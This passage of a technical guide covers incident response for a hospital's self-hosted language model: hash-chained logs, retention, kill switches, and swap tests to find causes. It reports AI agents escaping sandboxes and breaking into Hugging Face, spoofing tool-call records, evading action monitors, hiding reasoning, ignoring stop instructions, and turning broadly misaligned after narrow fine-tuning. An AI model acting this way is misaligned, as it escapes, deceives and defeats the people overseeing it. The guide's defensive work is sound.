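The symbol ‖ means that the computer joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. Changing one word in record 500 changes h₅₀₀, which changes h₅₀₁ and every later hash. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that it stops matching at record 500.

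The chain alone won't protect against someone who can rewrite the entire log, because they can recalculate the later hashes within minutes. It also won't reveal that someone has deleted the most recent records, since the shorter chain is still consistent. The hospital should therefore copy the latest hash and record number every ten minutes to a system that its log administrators can't change, perhaps at a partner hospital. An altered or shortened log then won't match the copy. Only the records added since the last copy remain exposed, at most about 140 at the average logging rate.

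Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a date set in advance, whereas a hash chain only detects tampering. The two work best together, because an administrator may misconfigure the storage and a hash chain can't restore a lost record. Neither shows that a record was accurate when the system wrote it.

Responders also need to preserve evidence outside the log. For example, hospital staff who clear a model's memory to stop an incident may destroy the incorrect allergy note that caused it. CoSAI advises responders to copy the weights and the document database before they contain an incident. When patients are in danger, the hospital should stop the harm first and then copy whatever evidence remains.

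### How much space the log takes

The estimate below assumes an average prompt of 4,000 tokens and 800 generated tokens, 500 of them for reasoning. Text and token IDs each take about 4 bytes per token, and everything else adds about 8 kilobytes per reply. The figures don't account for compression or backup copies.

| What the hospital keeps | Per reply | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record above | 46 KB | 0.9 GB | 340 GB |
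| The same, plus the 20 likeliest tokens at each step | 174 KB | 3.5 GB | 1.3 TB |
| The same, plus all activations | 1.4 GB | 28 TB | 10 PB |

The activation figure is based on 36 layers, each with 4,096 two-byte values per token. Storing activations for every reply would be impractical, and the hospital can recompute them from the saved tokens. Either of the smaller logs fits on one ordinary disk, so privacy is the main argument against keeping a full record.

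### Privacy and retention

Patients tell the hospital's model about pregnancies, addictions and suicidal thoughts. A complete log collects all of this in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could read it. Logging less protects patients but can leave an investigator with nothing useful. Microsoft's investigation playbook for its Copilot and Azure AI services starts from metadata: who used the system, when, and which resources it reached. Metadata works well for finding out whether someone saw a file they shouldn't have. For the methotrexate reply, it would show that a patient wrote at 9:12 and that the system opened the right leaflet, but not that the model recommended a fatal dose.

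Deleting full records early causes the same problem. Suppose the delay between the first bad reply and its discovery averages 60 days and follows an exponential distribution. The share of incidents in which a log kept for T days still contains that first reply is

1 − exp(−T / 60)

This gives 39% for 30 days, 95% for 180 days and 99.8% for a year. Very long delays are probably more common in practice than this distribution predicts. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the evidence would have been gone from a 30-day log.

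Tiered retention reduces the conflict by making older records harder to open. One reasonable arrangement for the hospital is:

| Tier | Contents | Period | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | Complete records | 30 days | On-call responders, who must enter a reason |
| Sealed | Complete records | Until 12 months | Two people together, such as the incident commander and the privacy officer |
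| Skeleton | Times, pseudonyms, settings, hashes, scores and drug names, without free text | 5 years | A few named analysts |
| Incident hold | Complete records connected with an open incident | Until the case closes | The investigation team |

The skeleton log would let staff trace everyone who asked about blood thinners, even after the conversations were deleted. It still contains health data, because a pseudonym linked to a list of drugs can identify a person. The hospital should keep the table that links pseudonyms to names on a separate system and log every use of it.

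Encryption also lets the hospital effectively delete records from a tamper-protected log. Removing a record from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain, and write-once storage doesn't allow deletion. The hospital can instead encrypt each record with a separate key, build the chain from the encrypted records and store the keys elsewhere. Destroying a key makes its record permanently unreadable and leaves the chain intact. The key store needs backups that follow the same deletion schedule, or an old backup will restore destroyed keys and make their records readable again.

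In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation already requires organizations to collect no more personal data than a purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act, however, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and it requires providers and users of these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices.

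Whether the hospital's model is high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk. A model that only drafts replies about opening hours would probably fall outside the list, while one that advises individual patients on doses may count as a medical device. The Act sets few requirements for what most logs must contain. It requires them to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, so a log could comply without preserving the raw output. The hospital should treat six months as the minimum retention period and record why it needs to keep logs longer.

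### The model's written reasoning as evidence

When a model reasons before it answers, the log can include that reasoning, even though many systems remove it before displaying the reply. The reasoning is text the model generated rather than a record of the computation behind the answer, so it may give investigators an incomplete or misleading account of why the model recommended a daily dose.

It is also becoming less informative in the most capable models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster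 than they expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

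A review of actions alone can also miss misbehavior. In another AISI test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, even though the tested version had its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated actions. An investigator has more time than a live monitor, but these results are a reason to keep records of both actions and reasoning.

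The hospital's 9-billion-parameter model is much less capable than those AISI tested. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) links the ability to solve problems without written reasoning to better pretraining, so a small model probably has to write down more of its work. The same OpenAI research found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. Many small open-weight models were trained on the output of larger ones, so an operator can't assume that theirs lacks this ability.

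Reasoning that reveals a fault deserves more weight than reasoning that appears sound. If a model gave the wrong dose and wrote that it was ignoring the drug leaflet in its prompt, investigators can test this by changing the leaflet and running the prompt again. If the reasoning looks sensible but the dose is wrong, the model may still be at fault.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running its own models, chiefly an internal research model, so it had no outside vendor to call. The incident shows how much investigators can learn from logs, and how they can still miss or misread what the logs contain. OpenAI published a 37-page account on August 26, and the evaluation group METR, which worked with Redwood Research, published a separate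 91-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's account describes three alerts. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network scanning. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On July 5, after that server failed, a second alert led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and resumed the tests two days later. Leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the messages. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and a third alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the break-in.

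Hugging Face also had evidence before anyone understood it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, its monitoring picked up signals during the attack, but the system didn't raise their priority as it should have, so nobody connected them in time.

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations by matching records. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had found the name of OpenAI's server. An operator's log should therefore preserve outside identifiers, such as server names and account numbers, in their original form. If the hospital's model changed a clinic's bookings, the hospital might need these identifiers to match its records with the clinic's.

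METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers reconstructed the events in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Without a timestamp on every tool call, the researchers had to estimate when actions happened, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

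The choice of logs also affected the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. METR then substantially expanded and revised its report. To check coverage, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that resets and early cut-offs had removed some of those agents' activity.

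OpenAI and METR differ on whether the agents corrupted the record. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had disguised a tool call. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". They may be describing different logs. The cases METR found were all small, obvious trials, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

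A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them. The hospital's booking system should keep its own log of each request it receives, in a place the model can't reach. A nightly check should compare that log with the model's, and staff should find the reason for any booking that appears in only one of them.

Both groups of investigators needed AI to read so much material, and both had requests refused. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that when the company sent commercial models a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline and the list of stolen credentials. This took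 hours instead of the days it would have expected, and none of that sensitive data left its systems. Filters also blocked METR's researchers until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response and that most organizations couldn't have switched models during a crisis. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model to switch to beforehand. For a hospital, keeping the data in-house may matter more than avoiding refusals, since its logs are full of patients' messages.

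AI models used to analyze logs can introduce errors. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. CoSAI adds that attackers can target AI tools used for forensics. For instance, a command hidden in a patient's message could redirect the model that later reads the log.

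The hospital should analyze its logs with a model from a different family than the one under investigation. The analyzing model should have no tools or network access. Before relying on its results, staff can mix 60 known bad replies into the logs. If the analyzing model finds all 60, then by the rule of three its miss rate for replies like those is below 5%, with 95% confidence.

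## Kill switches and narrower ways to stop harm

Containment is any action that stops or limits harm before staff know its cause. The hospital could shut its model down completely, or it could suspend the booking tool, hold back replies about doses, or slow the model down. A complete shutdown is the surest way to stop harm, but it leaves thousands of patients without replies.

### What counts as a kill switch

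A kill switch is a control outside the model's reach that stops the model or cuts off its ability to act. Narrower controls limit harm while letting more of the model's work continue.

| Control | What it does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Stops the model or all its actions | Nothing, until a person restarts it |
| Pause | Holds work in place so that it can resume | Held actions, once the pause ends |
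| Rate limit | Caps the number of replies or actions per hour | Harm at the same rate per reply, but in fewer replies |
| Automatic circuit breaker | Triggers a stop when a measurement crosses a limit | Everything, until the measurement crosses the limit |
| Output filter | Blocks individual replies | Tool calls, and any harmful replies the filter misses |
| Revoked credentials | Cancels the keys that give access to another system | Replies, and any action that doesn't need those keys |

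An instruction to stop works only if the model complies, so it can't serve as a kill switch. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested six models on a task that required several tool calls, with an instruction to halt placed in a tool's output. The models stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models stopped in only 8 of 100. When a program outside the model checked for the same instruction and ended the task, all 120 trials stopped.

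In another experiment, two OpenAI models received the instruction as a message in the conversation, which made it more noticeable. They acknowledged it in all 20 trials but finished the task anyway. Most of the models tested were older, and newer ones may comply more often, but an operator shouldn't rely on a misbehaving model to cooperate.

### Where an operator can cut

| Point | What a cut there stops | What it can miss |
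|---|---|---|
| Model process | New replies and tool calls | Queued actions, and software that restarts the process automatically |
| Network | Contact with other systems | Requests that have already left the machine |
| Credentials | Requests to systems that check them | Open sessions, and other keys created from the revoked one |
| One tool | Bookings, for example | Harmful replies |
| Scheduled jobs | Reminders or reports that start the model at set times | Conversations already under way |
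| Copies on other machines | The backup and test servers | Copies that nobody recorded |

No single measure stops a model completely, so a good kill switch applies several at once. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes a switch that revokes credentials, blocks outbound traffic, freezes queues and shuts down the sandboxes where agents run.

To stop the wrong-day bookings, the hospital should first revoke the model's key to the booking system. This blocks requests from every copy that uses the key, including copies nobody remembered. An agent may also have used its key to create temporary keys for other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a framework in which revoking a key also invalidates every key derived from it. The hospital should check that its own systems do the same.

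### Why actions can continue after a stop

Suppose an engineer stops the model after it has placed 30 booking requests in a queue. The queue is a separate program, so it will still deliver all 30. An action that has already started may also finish.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six software frameworks for building AI agents. The main tests used small programs with no AI model, so the results depended only on the frameworks. In at least one setup of each framework, an action took effect after the framework had reported the task as canceled. Usually the tool was running in a separate thread that the cancellation didn't reach. In four of the six, an action could also take effect after its time limit had passed.

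Pauses had a similar flaw. Five of the frameworks can wait for a person's approval, but in all five, another action from the same step could take effect during the wait, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. Khan then ran four AI models on tasks likely to trigger the fault, and an action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The fault occurred every time a model requested the actions together. On customer-service tasks that Khan hadn't written, models mostly made changes one at a time, so the fault is probably less common in ordinary use.

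Resuming can also cause harm. Two of the frameworks repeated an action that had been completed before the pause, which could create a duplicate appointment at the hospital. Temporal, a system that records each completed step, prevented the repetition, but actions could still take effect after a cancellation, a timeout or a pause.

Khan routes every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked the unapproved action in all 1,200 runs and added about a millisecond to each change. It can block only actions that go through it. The hospital could put a gate in front of its booking system and have the kill switch set it to refuse every request, including those already queued.

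### The restriction ladder

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe increasingly severe restrictions, from blocking individual users to destroying a model. They wrote for developers who keep the model's weights and let customers send it requests through an interface (API). They warn that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. That is true for a model's publisher, but the hospital runs its patient service on its own machines, so it has nearly the same control over that service as those developers have over theirs.

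| Restriction | What the hospital can do with its own copies | What it can do about copies that others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block a patient who misuses the model, or admit only certain clinics | Nothing |
| Frequency | Limit messages per patient or bookings per hour | Limit requests to the hospital's own systems |
| Capabilities | Filter replies, shorten conversations, or require approval for each action | Nothing |
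| Uses | Stop the model from answering dosing questions or using tools | Rely on a contract, or refuse access to the hospital's own tools |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or ban its return until an independent review | Ask the holder to stop |

The hospital may find it easier to restrict users than a commercial developer would, because it already knows who its patients are. It should not destroy the model until the investigation ends, because the weights are evidence.

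The last column matters if the hospital has given its adapter to a partner clinic. Once the clinic has the file, the hospital can't switch it off there. Before sharing the adapter, the hospital should get each recipient's written agreement to stop using it on request, and it should keep a list of everyone who has a copy.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. They also hope narrower options will make developers more willing to act as a precaution.

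### A rule for deciding when to stop

The hospital should stop the model when the expected harm from leaving it on exceeds the cost of an outage over the same period:

r × V × H > C

Here r is the share of replies that are harmful, V the number of replies in the period, H the average harm per harmful reply, and C the cost of the outage. H and C need the same unit. The example uses dollars, but a hospital could use days of healthy life. While r is uncertain, staff should use its upper bound, because a dangerous fault can look rare in a small sample.

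Suppose a nurse has read 4,000 randomly chosen replies in the 20 days since an engine update and found one harmful one. The observed rate is 2.5 in 10,000, but the 95% upper bound is about 12 in 10,000. In this example, a harmful reply does an average of $10,000 in harm. By day, patients who get no reply can phone a clinic, so each missing reply costs about $5 in staff time and delay. At night the clinics are closed and some patients go to the emergency department, so each missing reply costs about $20.

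| | Day (12 hours) | Night (12 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost of a complete outage | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Expected harm at the observed rate | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm at the upper bound | $190,000 | $47,000 |
| Decision | Stop | Keep running |

The observed rate alone would have kept the model running by day. The night decision is different because patients have fewer alternatives, not because there are fewer messages. If each missing reply costs c, then C = V × c, and V cancels from the rule:

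r × H > c

The hospital should therefore stop the model when more than 5 in 10,000 replies are harmful by day, or more than 20 in 10,000 at night. If a staffed phone line cut the night cost to $5 per missing reply, the hospital should stop the model at night too.

While the model is off, staff can reduce the uncertainty by reading more of the logged replies. If they read about 5,500 more and found none harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies would fall below 5 in 10,000. A dozen nurses could read that many in a day.

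For fatal advice, the rule almost always calls for stopping. If H is $10 million, the daytime limit is one in 2 million, which is too low for the hospital to verify. Staff should withhold dosing advice immediately after the methotrexate reply.

Staff can apply the same rule to holding back only some replies. Suppose a tenth of replies mention a dose and those replies account for 80% of the harm, as in the hospital's usual traffic. By day, holding them back costs $8,000 and avoids about $152,000 in expected harm, for a net benefit of $144,000, compared with $110,000 for a complete shutdown. The remaining replies should continue, because stopping them would cost $72,000 and avoid only about $38,000 in harm. At night, holding back the dose replies still costs $8,000 and avoids about $38,000 in harm, so it is worthwhile even though a complete shutdown is not.

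A partial shutdown works only if staff know where the harm is, and they can't learn that from one harmful reply in 4,000. Until they know more, stopping everything is the safer choice during the day.

### Stopping at once without stopping too much

The argument for stopping an automated system at once is that it can do a great deal of damage before anyone understands the fault. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Staff can also end an outage by restarting the system, while an overdose may do permanent harm.

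Japan's AI Safety Institute warns of the opposite mistake. An organization that can't tell how far a fault extends may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". The institute assesses systems on observability and controllability. Observability is how well staff can follow the system's internal state, data flows and reasons for its decisions. Controllability is how well they can limit the effects of its behavior. Together, these properties give four situations, shown here with hospital examples.

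| | Staff can control the behavior | Staff can't control the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe the cause** | Ideal: they find an outdated leaflet and remove only that | Limited control: they find the leaflet but have no way to remove it |
| **Staff can't observe the cause** | Limited observation: they can't find the leaflet, so they shut everything down | Unmanaged: they can neither find the cause nor stop the harm |

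Staff shut down more than necessary mainly because they can't see enough of what the system is doing. Better logs help, but staff also need to be able to switch off parts of the system separately. The institute recommends containing problems at the smallest possible unit, such as a single data source, outside service or model version. It also recommends a separate control interface with higher privileges that keeps working when the AI system fails. At the hospital, engineers should be able to reach the kill switch without going through the server they may need to stop.

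The warning is a good reason to shorten an outage, but not to delay it. When the possible harm is severe and staff don't know the cause, they can cut off services broadly first, then restore each one as they use the logs to rule it out. The institute's examples are hypothetical and don't measure the harm excessive shutdowns cause, so they can't show that organizations should wait longer before acting.

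### Agents that handle their own incidents

The institute also proposes that an AI system should choose the smallest effective cut. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a related idea in which agents detect and repair harm they have just caused. Each rule in AIR has three parts, written mostly in ordinary English.

| Part | Example from AIR | A version for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the tool that activates the rule | The tool that runs Python code | The booking tool |
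| Check: what counts as an incident | The agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder | The model has booked for someone other than the patient in the conversation |
| Remediate: what the agent should do | Delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed | Cancel the booking and confirm that no similar ones remain |

After each tool use, the agent checks the rules for that tool. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future tasks.

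Xiao and colleagues used GPT-5 for three types of agent. One wrote and ran code, another handled objects in a simulated home, and the third used websites. The agents attempted risky tasks, and people judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked.

| Agent | Incidents detected | Incidents repaired | False alarms on safe tasks | Run time on safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
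| Code | 542 of 567 | All 122 in categories where repair was possible | Not reported | Not reported |
| Simulated home | 143 of 143 | 134 | 0 of 50 | 1.44 times as long |
| Computer use | 44 of 47 | 43 | 0 of 35 | 1.40 times as long |

Detection was above 90% for every agent, but nothing could undo the damage in 18 of the 25 categories of coding risk, including posting sensitive files online. Those categories contained 445 of the 567 coding incidents. AIR checks for an incident only after the action, so it can't prevent the first case, and the rule written afterward can only help prevent later ones.

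There were no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%. The result is also less reassuring because the computer-use agent finished only 8 of its 35 safe tasks, and an agent that gets stuck early has fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

AIR's most serious limitation is that the agent checks its own work. A model that books an appointment for the wrong person may make the same mistake when it checks the booking. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending low-confidence cases to a person, but that won't catch mistakes the agent makes with high confidence. The hospital's 9-billion-parameter model would probably also be worse at checking than GPT-5. AIR could clean up minor mistakes, such as duplicate bookings, but it can't serve as a kill switch because it depends on the model's cooperation.

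### Who may pull the switch

O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop it. They also describe a hypothetical case in which a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off most users, but the rest still get strange replies. By five, the night team has found signs of a hack, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader shuts the model down without calling them, because the response plan allows it.

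The hospital could follow the same principle. Any nurse, pharmacist or receptionist could suspend the booking tool or hold back dosing replies, and the on-call engineer could stop the whole model. Nobody should face discipline for a good-faith stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Restarting should require the incident commander's approval, because people under pressure to restore service may underestimate the remaining risk.

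Automatic stops are best for harm that happens too quickly for people to prevent. A circuit breaker could suspend the booking tool after three attempts to book for the wrong patient. It shouldn't shut down the whole model whenever the guard model raises an alarm, because only about one in 112 of those alarms is correct. Staff also need a manual switch for faults that nobody foresaw when setting the limits.

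### Fallbacks and drills

Staff will hesitate to use the kill switch if it would leave patients without help. O'Brien and colleagues list an earlier model, ordinary software and human operators as possible fallbacks. An earlier version may contain the same fault, so the hospital needs at least one fallback that doesn't use any version of the model.

People can't take over all the work. At three minutes a reply, a nurse could answer 240 messages in 12 hours, so a full day's 16,000 would need 67 nurses. A simpler system could send every patient a fixed message with the emergency number and the clinic's phone number, and use a list of terms such as "chest pain" to flag urgent messages. If it flagged 5% of the day's messages, four nurses could answer those 800. Because the list will miss some emergencies, the fixed message should go to everyone immediately.

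Dehghantanha recommends holding regular drills and recording how long it takes to contain an incident. The hospital could put 20 bookings for fictional patients in the queue and, without warning, ask the on-call engineer to use the kill switch. Staff should keep timing until the booking system has accepted or refused the last booking, because the model process may stop much earlier. They should then check that no backup server has taken over, that scheduled jobs haven't restarted the model and that the old keys no longer work. At least one drill a year should take place at night, with senior staff unavailable.

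Even a well-resourced company can be slow to stop a misbehaving agent. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that the agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. On an ordinary day, the hospital's model would write about 3,300 replies in that time.

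## Finding the cause

After containing an incident, staff can look for its cause. For a self-hosted model, a cause is a part of the configuration that changes the failure rate when replaced. Suppose 1% of replies to questions about methotrexate recommend a daily dose. If the rate falls to 0.1% when staff restore January's adapter, but stays at 1% when they restore January's system prompt instead, the current adapter is a cause and the current prompt is not.

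### What counts as a cause

In ordinary software, a programmer can often find the faulty line, explain why it gives the wrong result and reproduce the failure by running the code again. But none of the model's 9 billion weights contains the word "daily" by itself, and the bad reply may appear only once in 100 tries. Even replacing the part responsible may only make the bad reply rarer.

An event can also come just before a failure without causing it. Suppose engineers update the inference engine on Monday and the first complaint arrives on Tuesday. The update is a possible cause, but engineers can rule it out if the failure rate is the same with the old engine. A patient's message may trigger a bad reply, but the hospital can't change what patients ask, so it has to find out why this configuration answers them badly.

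To find out why a model's failure rate rose, staff should replace each part of the current configuration with its version from the last configuration that had the lower rate. Lowering the temperature or switching to a much larger model might reduce the failure rate, but wouldn't explain why it rose. If the model has always had the fault, there is no earlier configuration with a lower rate, and staff can only compare alternatives, such as the base model without the adapter.

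Some failures need two parts together. Kaplan's harmful adapters, for example, affected Qwen's answers much more with reasoning off. At the hospital, the failure rates might look like this:

| | January's adapter | March's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning off | 0.1% | 1% |

Staff should start from the failing configuration and replace one part at a time. Replacing either part brings the rate back to 0.1%, so both are causes. If staff started from the healthy configuration instead, changing either part alone would have no effect, and they would wrongly rule out both.

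Sometimes either of two parts is enough to cause the fault. If a leaflet and a memory note both contain the wrong word "daily", correcting only one may leave the error rate at 1%. When no single replacement helps but restoring everything does, staff need to try replacing parts in pairs. Ten parts make 45 pairs, so staff should start with the parts that changed recently.

### Replaying a failure

The obvious first step is to rerun the logged conversation with the same random seed, but rounding differences can still change a word. Suppose the engine picks "No" whenever its random draw is below the probability of "No", and the draw is 0.5000. If rounding makes that probability 0.5001 in one run and 0.4999 in the next, the engine picks "No" in the first run and a different word in the second.

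These differences come from the order in which the computer adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A graphics processor divides long sums differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. A reply at 9:12 can therefore depend on how many other patients were writing at the time.

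The lab gave a 235-billion-parameter model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Batch-invariant inference avoids this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the engine. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the LMSYS version. That version also works above temperature 0 because each request has its own seed. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

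The slowdown can be greater when only some requests need exact repeatability. In a test in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), requiring a repeatable result for one of 11 requests run together cut total output from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. The paper's alternative generates text at normal speed, rechecks short stretches under fixed conditions and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead pads the batch to a constant size while the model writes its replies, which produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods.

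The hospital can reproduce a reply from March only if a repeatable mode was already on in March, because the original reply came from a batch that no longer exists. At 20,000 replies a day, or one every four seconds, the hospital may well have enough spare capacity to leave the mode on permanently.

Without that mode, staff can still replay the reply exactly by running the recorded tokens back through the model and reading the probability of each one. If the mistaken word "daily" had a probability of 50%, the model is prone to this mistake. If the probability was 1 in 8,000, the patient happened to receive an output the model rarely produces. Staff can also cut the reply after each sentence and generate 100 new endings from each cut. If harmful endings jump from 1% to 90% after one sentence of the reasoning, the reply went wrong at that sentence.

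Exact replay can also expose a mistake in the log. *DiFR* (2025) addresses how to verify a model's output when reruns don't match exactly, as happens when the software or the processor differs. If the replayed probabilities differ from the logged ones by far more than rounding could explain, the logged configuration is probably wrong.

### Swap tests

A swap test changes one part of the configuration at a time and compares failure rates. Staff choose messages that bring out the failure and run them many times through the failing configuration. They restore one part, run the same messages again and have the same judge label all the replies. They also run the messages through the full January configuration to confirm that the failure rate on these messages can fall.

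The number of replays depends on the two rates to be told apart, p₁ and p₂. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each configuration needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 1% and 0.1%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0010) / 0.009² ≈ 1,050

The results might look like this:

| Part restored to January's version | Harmful replies in 1,050 |
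|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| System prompt | 10 |
| Drug leaflets | 12 |
| Inference engine | 9 |
| Adapter | 1 |
| Everything | 1 |

The adapter is clearly the main suspect. The small differences among the other rows are what chance would produce.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more replays. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,700 replays per configuration. Failures are too rare in ordinary traffic to compare rates quickly, so staff should test with a varied set of methotrexate questions instead.

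Testing many parts also produces false leads. If staff test eight parts that have no effect, each at the 5% level, there is a 34% chance that at least one will seem to matter. Testing each part at about the 0.6% level reduces that chance to about 5%, but each configuration then needs about 1,720 replays. Testing eight parts plus the failing configuration would take about 15,500 replays, which is fewer than the number of replies the model normally produces in a day.

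### The main suspects

| Suspect | What to replace it with | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's fine-tuning | The previous adapter, then no adapter | Failures extend beyond the topics in the training data |
| A hidden trigger in downloaded weights | A copy from the original publisher, then a different model | The failing messages share an odd word or phrase |
| The chat template or tokenizer | The approved file | The approved tokenizer gives different token numbers for the logged text |
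| Retrieved documents or memory | The same prompt with one passage or note removed | The wrong dose appears in a passage |
| A hostile user | The same request in ordinary wording | The user tried many rewordings, or the message contains commands |

The template and tokenizer are the easiest to check. Staff can convert a logged conversation into tokens with the approved files and compare the result with the tokens in the log. If they differ, the model received different input, and no statistics are needed to show it. Staff still need a swap test to show that the difference caused the harm.

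Documents and memory need more care, because a harmful instruction can outlast the message that delivered it. Matsuoka points out that deleting an attacker's email doesn't remove an instruction that an agent has already copied into memory. Replacing the model doesn't remove it either, so if the failure continues after a replacement, staff should suspect stored text.

Even when a hostile user triggered the misbehavior, something in the configuration let the attack succeed. Staff should also run the hostile message through January's configuration. If it succeeds equally often there, the weakness predates the recent changes.

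### Why narrow training has wide effects

The operator's own fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data. In work that Kaplan summarizes, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, even asserting that AI should enslave humanity. The effect was small when the training data presented the same code as educational. Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the training. A swap test would need about 1,600 replays per configuration to detect a difference that small.

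An adapter can be the cause even if its training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's safety training, so a hospital that checks every training example and finds nothing wrong may still have an adapter that makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

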